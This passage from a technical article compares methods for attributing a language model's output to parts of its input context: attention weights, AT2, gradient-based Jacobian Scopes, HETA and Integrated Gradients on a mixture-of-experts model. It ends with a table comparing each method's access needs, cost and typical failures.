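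Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights for one example doesn't produce a realistic alternative model. They therefore trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. The original weights were better than the alternative ones at guiding a simpler classifier, which suggests that the originals contained real information about the words. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be the only correct account or just a plausible one.

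In 2019, Serrano and Smith found that attention weights partly predicted the effect of setting those weights to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. These experiments mostly concerned classifiers with far simpler attention than current language models, which have hundreds of attention heads. They give good reason to test attention scores before using them, but they don't establish how well attention works as an attribution method for text generation.

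The 2022 paper *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* tested whether removing an important feature changes the prediction in the direction that the sign of its score implies. Raw attention did especially badly, because an attention weight is never negative and so can't show that a feature works against the prediction. In the museum prompt, the sentence about the café would get a positive attention score even though removing it makes "Monday" more likely. Most of the other methods tested also had problems with signs, including some that combine attention with gradients.

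### Comparisons on generated text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with average attention and gradient norms on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset, using the top-k log-probability drop and the LDS as metrics. ContextCite did better than both baselines with only 32 runs per response. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

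This inconsistency makes attention difficult to use on a new model. The weights don't show whether the model is more like Llama or Phi in this respect, so a researcher has to run some removal experiments to find out.

Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with earlier attribution methods on accuracy and computing time, using models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They report that, over a wide range of speeds, no competing method was both faster and more accurate than AttriBoT. They measured accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, so a gradient method that correctly measured sensitivity to tiny changes would score lower wherever its ranking differed from the leave-one-out ranking.

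The comparison weakens the usual argument that gradients take less computation. In the earlier example with 200 sentences, AttriBoT's fastest combination took about as much computation as 1.5 runs over the full context. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, so it may take as much computation or more, though it has the advantage of using the target model rather than a smaller substitute.

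### Learning which attention heads to count

Averaging over heads treats them all as equally informative, which they are not. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. A head in layer 19 attended to the distances of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated text. Their method, AT2, learns how much each head should count by using removal experiments as training data:

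1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses.
2. For each one, block attention to a random half of the tokens, on average, and re-score a sentence of the response. Do this 32 times.
3. Record how much attention each head gave to each token in the original run.
4. Choose one coefficient per head so that the resulting scores predict the effects of the removals as well as possible.
5. For a new text, multiply each head's attention to a source by the head's coefficient and add up the results.

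The final score is

AT2(i) = Σ_h θ_h · Attn_h(i)

where θ_h is the coefficient of head h and Attn_h(i) is the attention it gave to source i, averaged over the tokens of the target. Suppose one head gives the first of two sentences 0.6 of its attention and the second 0.1, while another head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average ranks the second sentence higher, by 0.40 to 0.35. If the coefficients are 1.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the other, the first sentence wins by 0.61 to 0.17.

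AT2 learns one coefficient per attention head, so it has only 1,024 coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B. They all have the same value at first, so AT2 starts as average attention. Training then adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the tokens left in the context and the log-odds of the response sentence.

#### Accuracy and savings

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. Four of the datasets involved answering questions about a supplied text or summarizing it, and the other two involved finding which parts of a reasoning model's thoughts led to its answer. They measured the top-k log-probability drop, with k = 5, and the LDS.

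AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradient norms. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted with many runs for each example, even with Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. The LDS favours both AT2 and the surrogate over gradients and plain attention, so comparing AT2 with the surrogate is fairer than comparing either with the other methods.

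The coefficients also worked on new kinds of text. Training them on a general collection of instructions gave results similar to training them on the task itself. Coefficients learned with single tokens as the sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

Once trained, AT2 needs no removals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half the time of one forward pass, even including the time to recalculate attention weights that hadn't been stored, so it is more than 64 times as fast as a surrogate with 32 runs. However, training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as fitting 2,000 such surrogates, and each model needs its own training. AT2 therefore saves computation only when it is used to explain more than about 2,000 outputs from the same model.

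Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard less important passages from HotpotQA questions and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose which passages to discard using average attention or a 32-run surrogate. This test measured how useful the scores were, not how closely they matched the model's original behaviour.

AT2 gives each source a single score and doesn't represent interactions between sources. The useful attention heads may attend to both news reports about the bridge, in which case both would get high scores. Those scores would help a reader find the evidence, but they would poorly predict the effect of deleting only one report.

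### Gradients of the whole distribution

Gradient methods have also changed since these comparisons. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose three scores that differ in which property of the prediction they explain. Let y be the vector that the network produces just before it calculates the logits, and let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token i. Each score has the form

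influence(i) = ‖vᵀ J_i‖

where v is a direction in which y can change:

- For Semantic Scope, v is the vector that the model multiplies by y to get the target's logit. The score is the gradient norm of that logit.
- For Fisher Scope, v is the direction in which a small change to y alters the next-token probabilities most.
- For Temperature Scope, v is the direction of y itself. Moving y in this direction scales all the logits together, which makes the prediction more or less confident.

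Fisher Scope has to deal with a difficulty that doesn't arise for a single logit. The natural measure of change in a distribution is the KL divergence, but it is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero for every token. The first useful term is the quadratic one:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J_iᵀ F J_i δ

F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

Here δ is a small change to the embedding, W is the matrix that turns y into logits, and p is the vector of next-token probabilities. Because F depends only on W and p, the software can find F's most sensitive direction without running the network again. A single backward pass then gives all the scores.

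#### Results on six models

The experiments tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the other, it translates German to English. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the resulting drops in the correct token's log-probability into one score. Higher scores in the table are better.

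| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, last word | Qwen2.5 3B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best of the three Scopes was significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was modest, at most about 12%. Integrated Gradients performed clearly better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

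The two Scopes that ignore the target often did better than the methods that use it, even though the test measured the target's probability. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues suggest that likely predictions depend on the same tokens that change the whole distribution. This may be less true when the target is an improbable word.

Gradient times input gives a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing an embedding with zero, which is the replacement the test makes. Yet it beat Semantic Scope, a plain gradient norm, in only 6 of the 12 combinations. The linear estimate was evidently too inaccurate for this match to help consistently.

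The main comparison didn't include attention or any removal method, so it doesn't show whether these gradients can replace leave-one-out. They are fast to compute, though. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069, because the software calculated derivatives for the input but not for the model's parameters. In the timing tests for AT2, a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass, so the time needed to compute a gradient depends heavily on the implementation.

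### Combining attention, curvature and removal

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine all three families in one score:

HETA(i) = M(i) · [β S(i) + γ K(i)]

M(i) is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target through all the layers, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S(i) measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. K(i) is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking the token. β and γ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

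Curvature is meant to detect influence that a gradient misses in a flat region, but it helps only partly in the saturated example. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 0.010 after removing a. Adding the curvature at the same point raises the prediction to 0.030, but the actual fall is 0.117. A finite change can reach parts of the function that the slope and curvature at the starting point don't describe.

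Pramanik and colleagues report much higher scores for HETA than for the other methods they tested. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 for soft comprehensiveness on prompts with a distracting sentence, compared with 1.87 for Integrated Gradients, 1.42 for ContextCite and 0.41 for attention rollout. They also replaced the internal states of the top-ranked tokens and compared the effects with each method's ranking. The correlation was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients.

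There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- One measure subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on relevant text, so it can't exceed 1. HETA's reported results are between 4.25 and 5.10, and four of the other methods also exceed the maximum.
- With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four of the nine competing methods have exactly the same soft comprehensiveness on all three datasets. Attention rollout, for example, scores −1.48 each time.
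- The reported time for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens is 455 seconds on one A100 chip. Masking each token separately would take 512,000 runs, which would require more than ten times the chip's peak speed for a model of this size, even with caching.

Combining the signals may still be a good idea, but the results need independent replication before they count as evidence that HETA is better than removal, gradients or attention alone.

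### Integrated Gradients in mixture-of-experts models

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects the subnetworks, or experts, for each token. Integrated Gradients misses the jumps in output that occur when OLMoE switches between experts.

Suppose the output rises gradually by 0.2 along the path and also jumps by 0.5 when the router switches. The total change is 0.7, but the gradients add up to only 0.2. Taking more steps doesn't recover the missing 0.5, because the jump happens at a single point on the path.

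Nguyen tested this explanation by calculating the scores for OLMoE in two ways. In one, the router chose experts again at every step, and in the other, it kept the experts it had chosen for the real input. The table gives the median gap, over 60 questions, between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change.

| Steps | Router chooses again | Experts fixed |
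|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 200 steps, fixing the experts reduced the gap for 57 of the 60 questions. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. A gap of 17% remained, which suggests that switching between experts is the main cause but not the only one.

Fixing the experts also means that the scores apply to a network that can't switch experts, while the real model may switch them when a user removes a word. Leave-one-out accounts for any such switch because it compares the outputs of two complete runs.

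#### Why the rankings can still be useful

Nguyen also compared the Integrated Gradients rankings with five random orders, using 12 positions in each context. The Integrated Gradients rankings did better than random on 91% of targets when the top-ranked tokens were deleted first, and on 78% when they were inserted first.

The scores can fail completeness and still beat a random order on deletion and insertion tests, because these tests depend only on the order of the scores. If three tokens should score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but get 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their total is 65% too low but their ranking is correct. Beating a random order is also a low standard, because a method can do it by finding one or two important tokens. The results support using these scores to rank tokens in OLMoE, but not to say what percentage of the output each token caused.

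### Choosing between the methods

The methods that need less compute are most useful for making a shortlist. A user can rank 200 sentences with AT2 or a gradient, then remove the top ten one at a time, which takes 11 runs instead of 201. One more run with all ten removed shows whether they matter together, which single removals can miss if some of the sentences are duplicates. This procedure still misses any important sentence that the first method ranked below the top ten.

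| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation | Question answered | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities of a fixed output | One run per source, plus one | How much less likely is the output without this source? | Duplicated sources score near zero |
| ContextCite | Log-probabilities of a fixed output | 32 runs or more | What is the source's average effect when about half of the context is missing? | Strong interactions distort the scores |
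| Gradient norm | The model's weights | One forward and one backward pass | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this token? | Saturation hides influence, and there is no sign |
| Gradient times input | The model's weights | One forward and one backward pass | What does a linear estimate predict if the embedding becomes zero? | The estimate fails where the output curves |
| Integrated Gradients | The model's weights | Often 20–200 forward and backward passes | What is the token's share of the change from the baseline? | Scores depend on the baseline and miss sudden jumps |
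| Average attention | Attention weights | Very little if the software stored them | Which positions did the heads read from? | Attention sinks rank high, and reliability varies by model |
| AT2 | Attention weights, plus removals for training | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 training runs | What effect would removal have, judging by attention? | It ignores interactions and needs training for each model |
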